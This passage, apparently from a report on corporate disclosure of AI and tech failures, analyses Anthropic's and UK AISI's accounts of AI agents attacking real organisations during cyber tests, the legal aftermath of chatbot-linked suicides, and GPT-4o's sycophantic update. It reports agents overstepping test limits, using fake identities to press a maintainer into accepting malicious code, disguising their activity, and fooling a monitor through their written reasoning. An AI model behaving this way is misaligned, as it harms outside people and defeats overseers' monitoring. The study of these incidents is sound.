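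### How the blame moved from the test to the model

In July Anthropic put most of the blame on the test setup. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. Nobody had checked that the environment was sealed or watched the tests as they ran, and the instructions set no limits on where a model could look. Anthropic did criticise Claude Opus 4.7 for continuing to attack after it recognised that its target was real, and Mythos 5 for going to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior". But it stressed that its most recent model had stopped by itself when it realised that the target was real.

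A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the company's operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In one experiment, staff showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. Replays also weakened the case for praising the most recent model. It carried on attacking in most of them, and Anthropic now thought the model's original decision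 to stop might have been luck.

This revision ran against Anthropic's interests, because an outside firm shared responsibility for the main fault identified in July, while Anthropic alone is responsible for a fault in Claude. The September assessment also contains an admission that would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and for the second it left out some training tasks meant to teach the model to accept limits. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so the company chose it. At the time, Anthropic had little evidence that the tasks helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazier. The company is now "reasonably confident" that removing them was a mistake.

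Anthropic had already disclosed in its August post that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. During a freeze of about a month, staff flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use as faulty. A plaintiff could offer both statements as party admissions to argue that Anthropic knew its training had weaknesses. Rule 407 would probably exclude evidence of the later repairs, but in most courts it would not exclude the explanation of what had gone wrong.

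Other developers can also use that explanation. Anthropic told its outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may turn out to be false. Testers also have to confirm that each challenge has a permitted solution. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder about limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

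The finding about monitoring may be the most valuable. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When staff showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Any company with a similar monitor can check for the same weakness.

### The British case

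The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a separate case in its own work. On July 28 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained the problem within about an hour. AISI published its *Incident Report* a week later. In 122 runs of one challenge, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

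AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. It blamed itself for not revisiting that choice as models improved and for having no monitoring designed to watch a test in progress. Mistakes in the instructions had also led some agents to treat the challenge as if it had no permitted solution. AISI said this did not fully explain the behavior, because in some runs the agents overstepped even with the right instructions. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely. That put the emphasis on testing, where AISI was at fault.

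AISI and Anthropic shared findings while they investigated, and published separate analyses on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and that these "impacted real people and organizations". According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which compares the two accounts, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also judged the model's overreach slightly less serious than in the malicious-software case, partly because AISI's mistake had made it nearly impossible to succeed honestly.

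Anthropic and AISI both replayed the incident with changes, and their results seem to conflict at first. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% after staff edited its earlier reasoning to mention harm to real people. AISI started its replays just before the model submitted the code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). It inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, and the model still attacked every time. When AISI also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

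Timing probably explains the difference. When Anthropic replayed the middle and late stages of the attack, Mythos 5 stopped in only 5% of cases, even with clear signs that the people were real. A warning seems to work much better before the model has started on a course of action than after.

The more important disagreement is about progress. Anthropic reported that newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. In AISI's tests, Järviniemi and colleagues also saw improvement, but newer Claude models more often wrote that they might be under test. Those models may behave better because they suspect a test, so the improvement might not carry over to real work. For a customer deciding how far to trust a new Claude model, this caveat matters at least as much as Anthropic's percentages. AISI also found that the problem went beyond one company. Six of the seven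 Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested this way frequently attacked even though, when asked directly, they said that attacking would harm real people.

UK AISI has no product to sell, which makes its doubts about Claude more credible. But it was not a neutral judge of its own test, and it depends on AI companies for access to models with their safeguards switched off. It has promised to share the transcripts with METR for a third opinion. In the meantime, it paused its riskiest tests and then resumed most of its work around October 1, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

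### What Meta and Google confirmed

By August 5, the technology news outlet The Information had reported that a Meta model hacked another company during testing. Meta then confirmed the incident, as CNN reported that month. The September list of the summer's incidents in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) links to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts, but for Meta it links to a Reuters story about The Information's report. This suggests that Meta had published nothing comparable by then.

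In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained that Meta's test, like Anthropic's, had been online by accident. He thought the failure common to all the cases was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Other developers can act on this explanation, but they can't learn from it why Meta's model attacked a real company or whether Meta's staff had missed any warnings.

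Google confirmed its own case in September. The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies, and called it the first known breakout by Google's AI. Google's confirmation came more than a month after Anthropic had urged other laboratories to search their records, but the timing alone does not show whether Google was slow to find the intrusions or slow to disclose them.

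### Why Anthropic spoke, and what it cost

OpenAI's admission had made it less risky for Anthropic to disclose its incidents. In its July post, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own cases differed. It said that it had found them through its own review, that Claude had used an open connection whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw, that the main fault lay in the test setup, and that the most recent model had stopped. All four differences favoured Anthropic, but the last two no longer held after the September assessment.

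A company that sells itself on safety can benefit from such comparisons. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was marketing, and its analyst Chirag Mehta parodied the message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Marketing may explain the tone of the July post, but it does not explain the September post well, because there Anthropic made its model look worse and admitted a training mistake that outsiders were unlikely to discover.

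Anthropic's July disclosure was largely voluntary. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities, commits it to publishing risk reports every three to six months. But in September it was still setting up a regular process for reporting on model behaviour between those reports, with criteria for what to report and when. By the autumn Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which brings its own disclosure duties.

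Press coverage did not always reflect the company's careful distinctions. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) correctly reported that a misunderstanding had left the test online. A day later, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the models "broke out" of their test environment, although Anthropic had said the connection was already open. TechSpot called the August post a mea culpa in "classic corpo-speak".

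The Record reported that the disclosures had also rattled policymakers and raised questions about liability. Forkast reported that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, used AISI's findings to press for his AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year.

Anthropic continued to publish tests of model misconduct after the headlines about Claude Opus 4's blackmail in a May 2025 test, which Goldman had feared would lead other companies to disclose less. In a summer 2026 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic described new simulations designed to bring out serious misconduct in models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Testing rivals' models alongside Claude has scientific value, and it also makes it harder for headline writers to single Claude out.

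Meta's behaviour fits Goldman's prediction better, since the company commented publicly only after reporters had published the story. But companies kept quiet about embarrassing failures long before the press covered Claude and blackmail, so Meta's silence is weak evidence that this coverage discouraged it from speaking.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic has not named the organisations that Claude entered. It released the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions but withheld the other six transcripts. In July it said this was to protect the victims. That is a reasonable ground for redaction, but withholding the transcripts also keeps outsiders from checking most of the company's conclusions.

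In its July account, Anthropic blamed the most basic fault on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular but did not explain who had misunderstood what. It added that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This wording commits Anthropic to fixing the problem without accepting legal responsibility, which would help it if the two companies ever disputed who should pay.

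The September assessment could also reassure readers too much. Anthropic wrote that Claude had not coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents. It noted that the assessment did not cover the British case, but AISI had publicly reported signs of both behaviors there five weeks earlier: an agent had edited its activity to look harmless, and one agent had left instructions that later agents used.

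Anthropic was most guarded in October, when *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some involving US government websites. The report named none of the organisations and gave less detail than usual, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Others identified some of them. Before the report came out, Philadelphia police announced that a Claude model had sent them a false tip about an unsolved homicide (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*), but Bot Mutiny reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Axios identified another case, in which Claude had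 got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia, and Anthropic confirmed it.

The dates suggest that Anthropic's main weakness was in detecting incidents. Once it had found something, it usually published fairly quickly.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Claude break-in | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | September 9 |
| First three Claude break-ins | From April 2026 | Anthropic, by July 24 | July 30 |
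| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Anthropic, over two months later | October 9 |
| Attacks during the British test | July 25–28 | AISI, on July 28 | August 4 |

Anthropic promised independent investigators more access than OpenAI did. METR spent six days at OpenAI, but its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

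Anthropic also faced less legal risk than a company that a bereaved family might sue. The two victims it reached in July learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, three days before it published. They had lost data and credentials, but nobody had been hurt. Using the decision rule's invented figures, suppose these conditions cut the legal harm from disclosure from 60 to 20, and OpenAI's earlier admission cut the reputational harm from 20 to 10. If the penalties for concealment stayed the same, disclosure would become the less harmful choice for Anthropic once the chance of exposure passed 15%, instead of 40%.

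Low legal risk does not fully explain the disclosures, because Anthropic could have stopped at the July account without mentioning its training mistake. The risk also rose in November, when nonprofits sued Anthropic and four other companies, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models.

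## Deaths linked to chatbots, contested by OpenAI and settled by Character.AI

Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, alleging that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide. The alleged harm is more serious than in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, where nobody was physically hurt. OpenAI has fought the claims in court while publishing general accounts of where its safeguards fall short. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle five cases in January 2026 without disclosing the terms.

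### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI published its most candid account of a chatbot failure in spring 2025, before any family had sued it over a death. On April 24 and 25 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

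OpenAI admitted in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that "we fell short" but explained little. The blogger Willison (2025) found the post "relatively thin". He was much happier with the May 2 follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down.

In the follow-up, OpenAI explained the probable cause of the fault. During training, a model writes answers and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believed that the new signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial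 when staff tested it alone.

OpenAI then described how its review had missed the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related issues. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and launched it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote. It promised to let behavioural problems block future launches even when it could not measure them precisely.

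OpenAI's post is a full public analysis that another developer could use to add a test for sycophancy and give expert testers the power to delay a release. OpenAI also had less to fear from publishing it than it would a few months later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so the company could hardly have hidden a change in the model's personality, and it could reverse the change within a day. But a plaintiff's lawyer would be interested in OpenAI's statements that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that it recognised such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

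### What OpenAI conceded on the day the Raines sued

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on April 11. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and encouraged his plans when it should have ended the conversations and directed him to help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company.

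The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" weighed heavily on it, but it did not name the Raines or discuss any particular death. It had planned to publish more after its next major update but decided to do so sooner. The cases evidently influenced that decision, though OpenAI did not say whether it had known that a lawsuit was coming.

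OpenAI's most important concession was that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI also conceded that it had sometimes failed to block harmful content because its classifier, an automated system that rates messages, had underestimated how serious the content was. In an earlier post, OpenAI had acknowledged instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

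These admissions are useful to other developers, because a company that tests its chatbot with one alarming message at a time will miss a failure that appears only after hundreds of messages. But OpenAI gave no failure rate and did not say when it had discovered the problem. In May it had admitted choosing badly between test results and testers' doubts. In August it described a general weakness in the technology, but it identified no decision as mistaken and gave no comparable account of how its staff had handled the problem.

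### What OpenAI argued in court

OpenAI filed its response to the complaint on November 25. It called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of his chats showed that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

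OpenAI's lawyers also attributed any harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the misuse argument as applying only to the "extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the death. Lawyers routinely plead such fallback defences because a defendant that leaves one out of its answer may lose the chance to use it.

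OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit does not formally contradict its August post, because a company can admit that its safeguards sometimes fail and still deny that a failure caused a particular death. Suicide often has several contributing causes, and OpenAI was entitled to give the court conversations that the parents had left out. But OpenAI's best statistic does not rebut the weakness it had conceded. In its own example from August, ChatGPT gives the right referral first and a harmful answer later, so a chatbot could refer someone to help 100 times and still fail in that way. The parents allege that ChatGPT often gave no warning at all, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm without ever stopping a conversation.

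OpenAI seems to have anticipated how its answer to the lawsuit would look. On the day it filed, it published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which offered the family its "deepest sympathies" and explained that the company, as a defendant, had to respond to serious allegations. It acknowledged that the response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". Gizmodo's headline still focused on a dead teenager's rule violations. A conditional defence can therefore damage a company's reputation even when it carries almost no legal risk.

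The two sides also disagreed about how much of the record to make public. OpenAI submitted the chat transcripts under seal and said that it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited openly. In December it reported that the Raines had chosen to keep only a selected portion sealed. Privacy was a sound reason for OpenAI's caution, but the privacy at stake was mainly the family's, and the family preferred more disclosure than the company had offered.

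### How plaintiffs quote the posts

The Raines' law firm, Edelson, soon cited the August post in its *First Amended Complaint*, under a heading that begins "OpenAI Now Admits". The firm argues that OpenAI knew its safeguards degraded in long conversations and concealed this from customers and regulators while continuing to sell the product.

The post is good evidence that the weakness existed, which matters for the family's strict product liability claims. In California, plaintiffs can prove that a design was defective by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the family's lawyers argue that nobody expects safety features to "degrade" in normal use. The post is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew before Adam died, because the company wrote only that it had "learned over time", without giving a date. The parents will probably need internal messages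 and test results from discovery to prove earlier knowledge and support their demand for punitive damages.

Other plaintiffs rely on the spring posts. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, and its *A.Brooks AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025) concerns a man who alleges that ChatGPT drew him into weeks of delusion that spring. Both complaints quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The date of each person's injury affects what that quotation can prove.

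| Plaintiff | Time of the alleged harm | OpenAI statement quoted | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | March 2025 | Spring posts on the April update | A tendency in GPT-4o, though the update came later |
| Raine | Before April 11, 2025 | August post on long conversations | A defect, and perhaps earlier knowledge |
| Brooks | Largely May 2025 | Spring posts on the April update | Knowledge of the danger before much of the harm |
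| Brooks | Largely May 2025 | October figures on users in distress | The scale of the risk |

Lines's lawyers are stretching the quotation, because OpenAI was explaining an update that it released about four weeks after his attempt. OpenAI's remark that it had been discussing sycophancy for a while supports them better, although that also lacks a date. Brooks is in a stronger position because most of his three-week episode, which ended on May 24 according to the transcript in his complaint, followed OpenAI's May 2 post on the dangers of a model that validates everything. OpenAI had already withdrawn the faulty update by May 2, and it can argue that it had fixed the problem it described. Even so, this is an example of a public analysis helping a later plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger.

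Brooks's lawyers also quote a support agent who wrote to him that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". California's rule on employees' statements is narrower than the federal rule, so OpenAI could argue that the agent had no authority to speak for the company. It could hardly make that argument about its own posts.

The plaintiffs have found evidence in routine safety publications as well. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported how the older GPT-4o performed on a harder test with several rounds of conversation. In the category covering self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 73.5%, against 100% on single questions. The Raines' lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally judged the model almost entirely by the easier test. A company that improves its tests and publishes the new scores thus gives opponents evidence of how poor the old tests were.

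The family's central allegation also relies on rules for model behavior that OpenAI chose to publish. According to the complaint, guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with an instruction to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and not end the conversation. In February 2025 it moved self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a section on risky situations, though the model still had to avoid encouraging or enabling it. The parents allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep people using the product. In its August post, OpenAI gave a different history, saying it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm and respond with empathy. Internal records should show which account is more accurate, and whether staff chose the new approach for clinical or commercial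 reasons.

The lawyers make some conflicting arguments. They treat the August post as a damning admission, but in the same complaint they call its explanation about long conversations "a distraction" from OpenAI's decision to drop its refusal rule. They also allege that OpenAI failed to acknowledge any safety problems until the suit, which the May post contradicts. Courts allow both plaintiffs and defendants to argue alternative positions that conflict. But this can discourage a company from publishing, since plaintiffs can use the same post against it as both a confession and an evasion.

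A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to add parental controls within a month, and it introduced them in September. The Raines' lawyers called the changes cosmetic, partly because parents had to find the controls and switch them on. Because the family is suing under strict liability in a California court, *Ault* may allow a jury to hear about the changes.

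### What OpenAI still publishes

The lawsuits did not stop OpenAI from publishing about suicide. On October 27, 2025, two months after the Raines sued, it released OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Working with more than 170 mental health experts, it reported, it had cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that came to

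0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

Researchers and health services could not have obtained this figure elsewhere, and OpenAI must have known it would look bad. By the end of the year, Brooks's lawyers had put it in his complaint. The estimate makes it harder for the company to argue later that it could not foresee conversations with suicidal users. It does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because some people in any population that large will be suicidal.

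OpenAI has not published an analysis of any individual death. By February 2026 it was asking readers, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), to "reserve judgment" and let the facts emerge in court. The company has a strong reason other than liability for not publishing one, because an account of a death would expose someone's private conversations. But privacy does not prevent it from explaining when it learned that safeguards weakened in long conversations, or who decided to keep the model on sale, since those questions concern its own conduct. In May 2025 it answered similar questions about the sycophantic update within a week.

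Legal risk seems to have affected which kinds of facts OpenAI releases more than how much it releases. The company still publishes failure modes, test scores and plans for new safeguards, but it has become much less willing to describe the decisions that preceded a failure. Other explanations are possible, because the April update was a single event with a clear beginning and end, while the deaths involve many conversations over many months. Internal drafts of the August post would show whether lawyers removed anything.

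### Where the cases against OpenAI stand

Most of the private suits are now in one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, where a single judge manages cases that raise the same questions. In November 2025, seven plaintiffs asked for coordination of eight cases, five of which concerned deaths. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), two of the eight involved minors, and four included claims based on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The group had grown to 12 cases by February 3, the date of San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

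OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a new judge took over, and nobody could file a motion to force OpenAI to hand over documents during the pause. The Raines had the most to lose from waiting because they had sued more than two months before the plaintiffs who sought coordination. Coordination also helps plaintiffs, because families don't each have to fight for the same records, and their lawyers expected to need terabytes of OpenAI's data.

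In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The defendants by then included Microsoft. On December 1 the proceeding covered 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A father in Lebanon filed one of them, and his 15-year-old son is the subject of KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. No trial date had been made public, nor had any ruling on whether OpenAI is liable for any of the deaths.

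OpenAI is also contesting similar claims in a federal suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

State governments do not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death if they can show that OpenAI misled consumers about the chatbot's safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, makes claims under the state's consumer protection law and for public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The state's lawyers open by answering OpenAI's web page for parents with "Not so." They claim personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. They allege everything else on "information and belief", the usual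 phrase for things a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states shared lawyers and large blocks of identical text, but each filed in its own courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and cite its admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

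With Florida's case, nine state courts may now decide many of the same questions, and they may not agree. OpenAI cannot resolve all these cases by winning in San Francisco. The states' suits create a different incentive from the families' suits. Under consumer protection law, a company can be held liable for promising too much, so frank statements about a product's limits can help its defence. OpenAI could cite the August 2025 post to show that it had warned the public about long conversations. The states could reply that few parents read a technical caveat on a company blog, and that OpenAI told them something else in its advertising.

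### Why the case against Character.AI survived

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that Character.AI failed to prevent him from forming a harmful relationship with a chatbot and did not respond properly when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. Her lawyers have described the suit as the first US wrongful-death case against an AI company. She named Google because the founders had worked on related technology there, and because Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal that also licensed some of Character.AI's technology.

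In May 2025 the federal judge hearing the case let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as free speech, but the judge declined to accept that argument so early in the case. She also allowed product liability claims to continue where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

After that ruling, the companies faced further discovery and possibly a trial, and had lost their strongest chance of ending the case cheaply. The ruling did not decide who was right, and Garcia still had to prove her factual allegations. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy.

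Character.AI changed its product before it settled. In October 2025, as it faced more lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, it announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks. The company cited "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should interact with the technology, without admitting that its chatbots had harmed anyone. Lawyers for the families questioned how the ban would work and worried about how suddenly losing access would affect teenagers who had become dependent on the characters.

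A court filing on January 7, 2026, disclosed the settlement of Garcia's case. The defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The agreement was "in principle", which usually means the parties have agreed on the main terms but not completed the paperwork. The companies admitted no liability in the filings, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

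Nearly a week after news of the settlement, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had represented the families, issued a joint statement. They praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers and promised to continue working together. The endorsement is valuable for Character.AI's reputation, particularly because it comes from the firm that had accused the company of contributing to children's deaths. The firm also represents many of the people suing OpenAI. Readers cannot tell whether the lawyers had examined the new safeguards closely or whether the settlement required them to make a statement.

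Character.AI's ban may protect more teenagers than another long post about safeguards would, but other developers can learn little from it about what went wrong. They can see that the company considered open-ended chat too risky for minors, or too expensive to defend, but not what its tests had shown, which warnings staff had received, or whether a narrower change would have worked.

The two companies probably responded differently in large part because their legal positions differed. Character.AI and Google had lost an important ruling and faced a handful of filed cases when they settled. OpenAI has not yet had a comparable ruling in San Francisco, and many more potential claimants are watching it. If it paid the first few families generously, it could expect more to come forward.

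### What a confidential settlement buys

A settlement is a contract in which the defendant typically pays a sum and denies fault, and the plaintiff gives up the claim and asks the court to dismiss the case. A confidentiality clause usually covers the amount and sometimes the evidence. Lawyers may have to return or destroy documents obtained in discovery. Confidentiality clauses generally cannot prevent a witness from answering a subpoena or speaking to a regulator. A judge often has to approve a settlement on behalf of a child, but may allow the parties to keep the figures private.

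Settling gives a bereaved family payment without years of appeals or the risk of losing. It also spares them a trial at which the defendant's lawyers would question them about their child's mental health and their own conduct at home. OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit shows what that defence can look like. A company that settles avoids a jury's verdict, keeps its executives off the witness stand, and leaves the next plaintiff without a publicly known sum to bargain from.

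When a case settles, the public loses the testimony, documents and ruling it might have produced. In Garcia's case, a trial might have established what Character.AI knew about young users' attachment to its characters. An appeal could have decided whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, at least in the federal courts of three states. Other lawyers can still cite the May 2025 decision, but no other judge has to follow it.

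*Hush Money* (1999), by the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, examines who pays for this silence when a company faces one plaintiff now and may face others later. Because publicity would help the later plaintiffs, the first can ask for extra money to keep the settlement secret. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the first family's claim is worth 10 units and three other families have claims of the same size. Each of the other families has an 80% chance of coming forward and being paid if the first case ends publicly, but only a 30% chance if it ends in secret.

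| | Public settlement | Secret settlement, gain split equally |
|---|---|---|
| First family receives | 10 | 17.5 |
| Three later families expect to receive | 3 × 0.8 × 10 = 24 | 3 × 0.3 × 10 = 9 |
| Company expects to pay | 34 | 26.5 |

Secrecy saves the company 15 units on later claims. If it splits that saving evenly with the first family, each is 7.5 units better off, while the later families, who take no part in the negotiation, lose the full 15.

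*Secrecy and Safety* (2005), by Daughety and Reinganum, models a company that sells a product over two periods. Customers in the second period can learn how safe the product is from settlements in the first. Secret settlements remove that information, so the company has less reason to pay for a safer replacement, and the average product on sale is less safe than it would be if the company had committed to openness. Secrecy can also hurt the company, because customers who know that it settles in secret may suspect that the product is unsafe and buy less. If outsiders could verify its openness cheaply enough, the company might choose openness voluntarily. For an AI company, an independent investigation like METR's could provide some of that verification if the company does not restrict it too tightly.

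The model fits Character.AI only partly. Newspapers around the world had reported Garcia's allegations long before she settled, so confidentiality hid the settlement amount and the internal evidence but could not hide the danger from parents or other families. Character.AI had also already restricted its product, whereas the company in the model keeps selling a dangerous product because nobody knows about the danger. The model fits cases better where the public has not yet heard of a defect, as with some of General Motors' settlements over its ignition switch.

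There are good reasons to allow secret settlements. If companies could not buy secrecy, they might offer less money or fight for longer, and this would hurt families who never asked to become a source of public information. A disclosed payment can also mislead, because companies sometimes settle weak claims to avoid the higher cost of a trial. Banning secret settlements would not guarantee trials or make company files public, since many cases would still settle.

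These arguments are strongest for keeping the amount paid and a family's private records confidential. They are much weaker for evidence that a product remains dangerous, and some laws limit settlements that hide such evidence. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act makes any part of an agreement unenforceable if it conceals a public hazard, which includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. It is unclear whether a chatbot would qualify, and Character.AI could argue that its ban on open-ended chats for minors had removed the hazard before it settled. California restricts settlements that hide the facts of sexual assault or harassment claims, but lets the parties keep the amount private. It has no equivalent rule for deaths linked to a product, so OpenAI and the families in San Francisco could settle without publishing what discovery revealed about OpenAI's safeguards.

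## How Cruise and Tesla handled evidence of crashes

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), knew within hours that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, but its staff did not mention this when they briefed regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. Tesla received detailed data on a fatal Florida crash within minutes, but told the victim's family that it did not have the data. The family's lawsuit went to trial more than six years after the crash.

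### What Cruise knew by breakfast

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the light, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and directed the car to pull over, which dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

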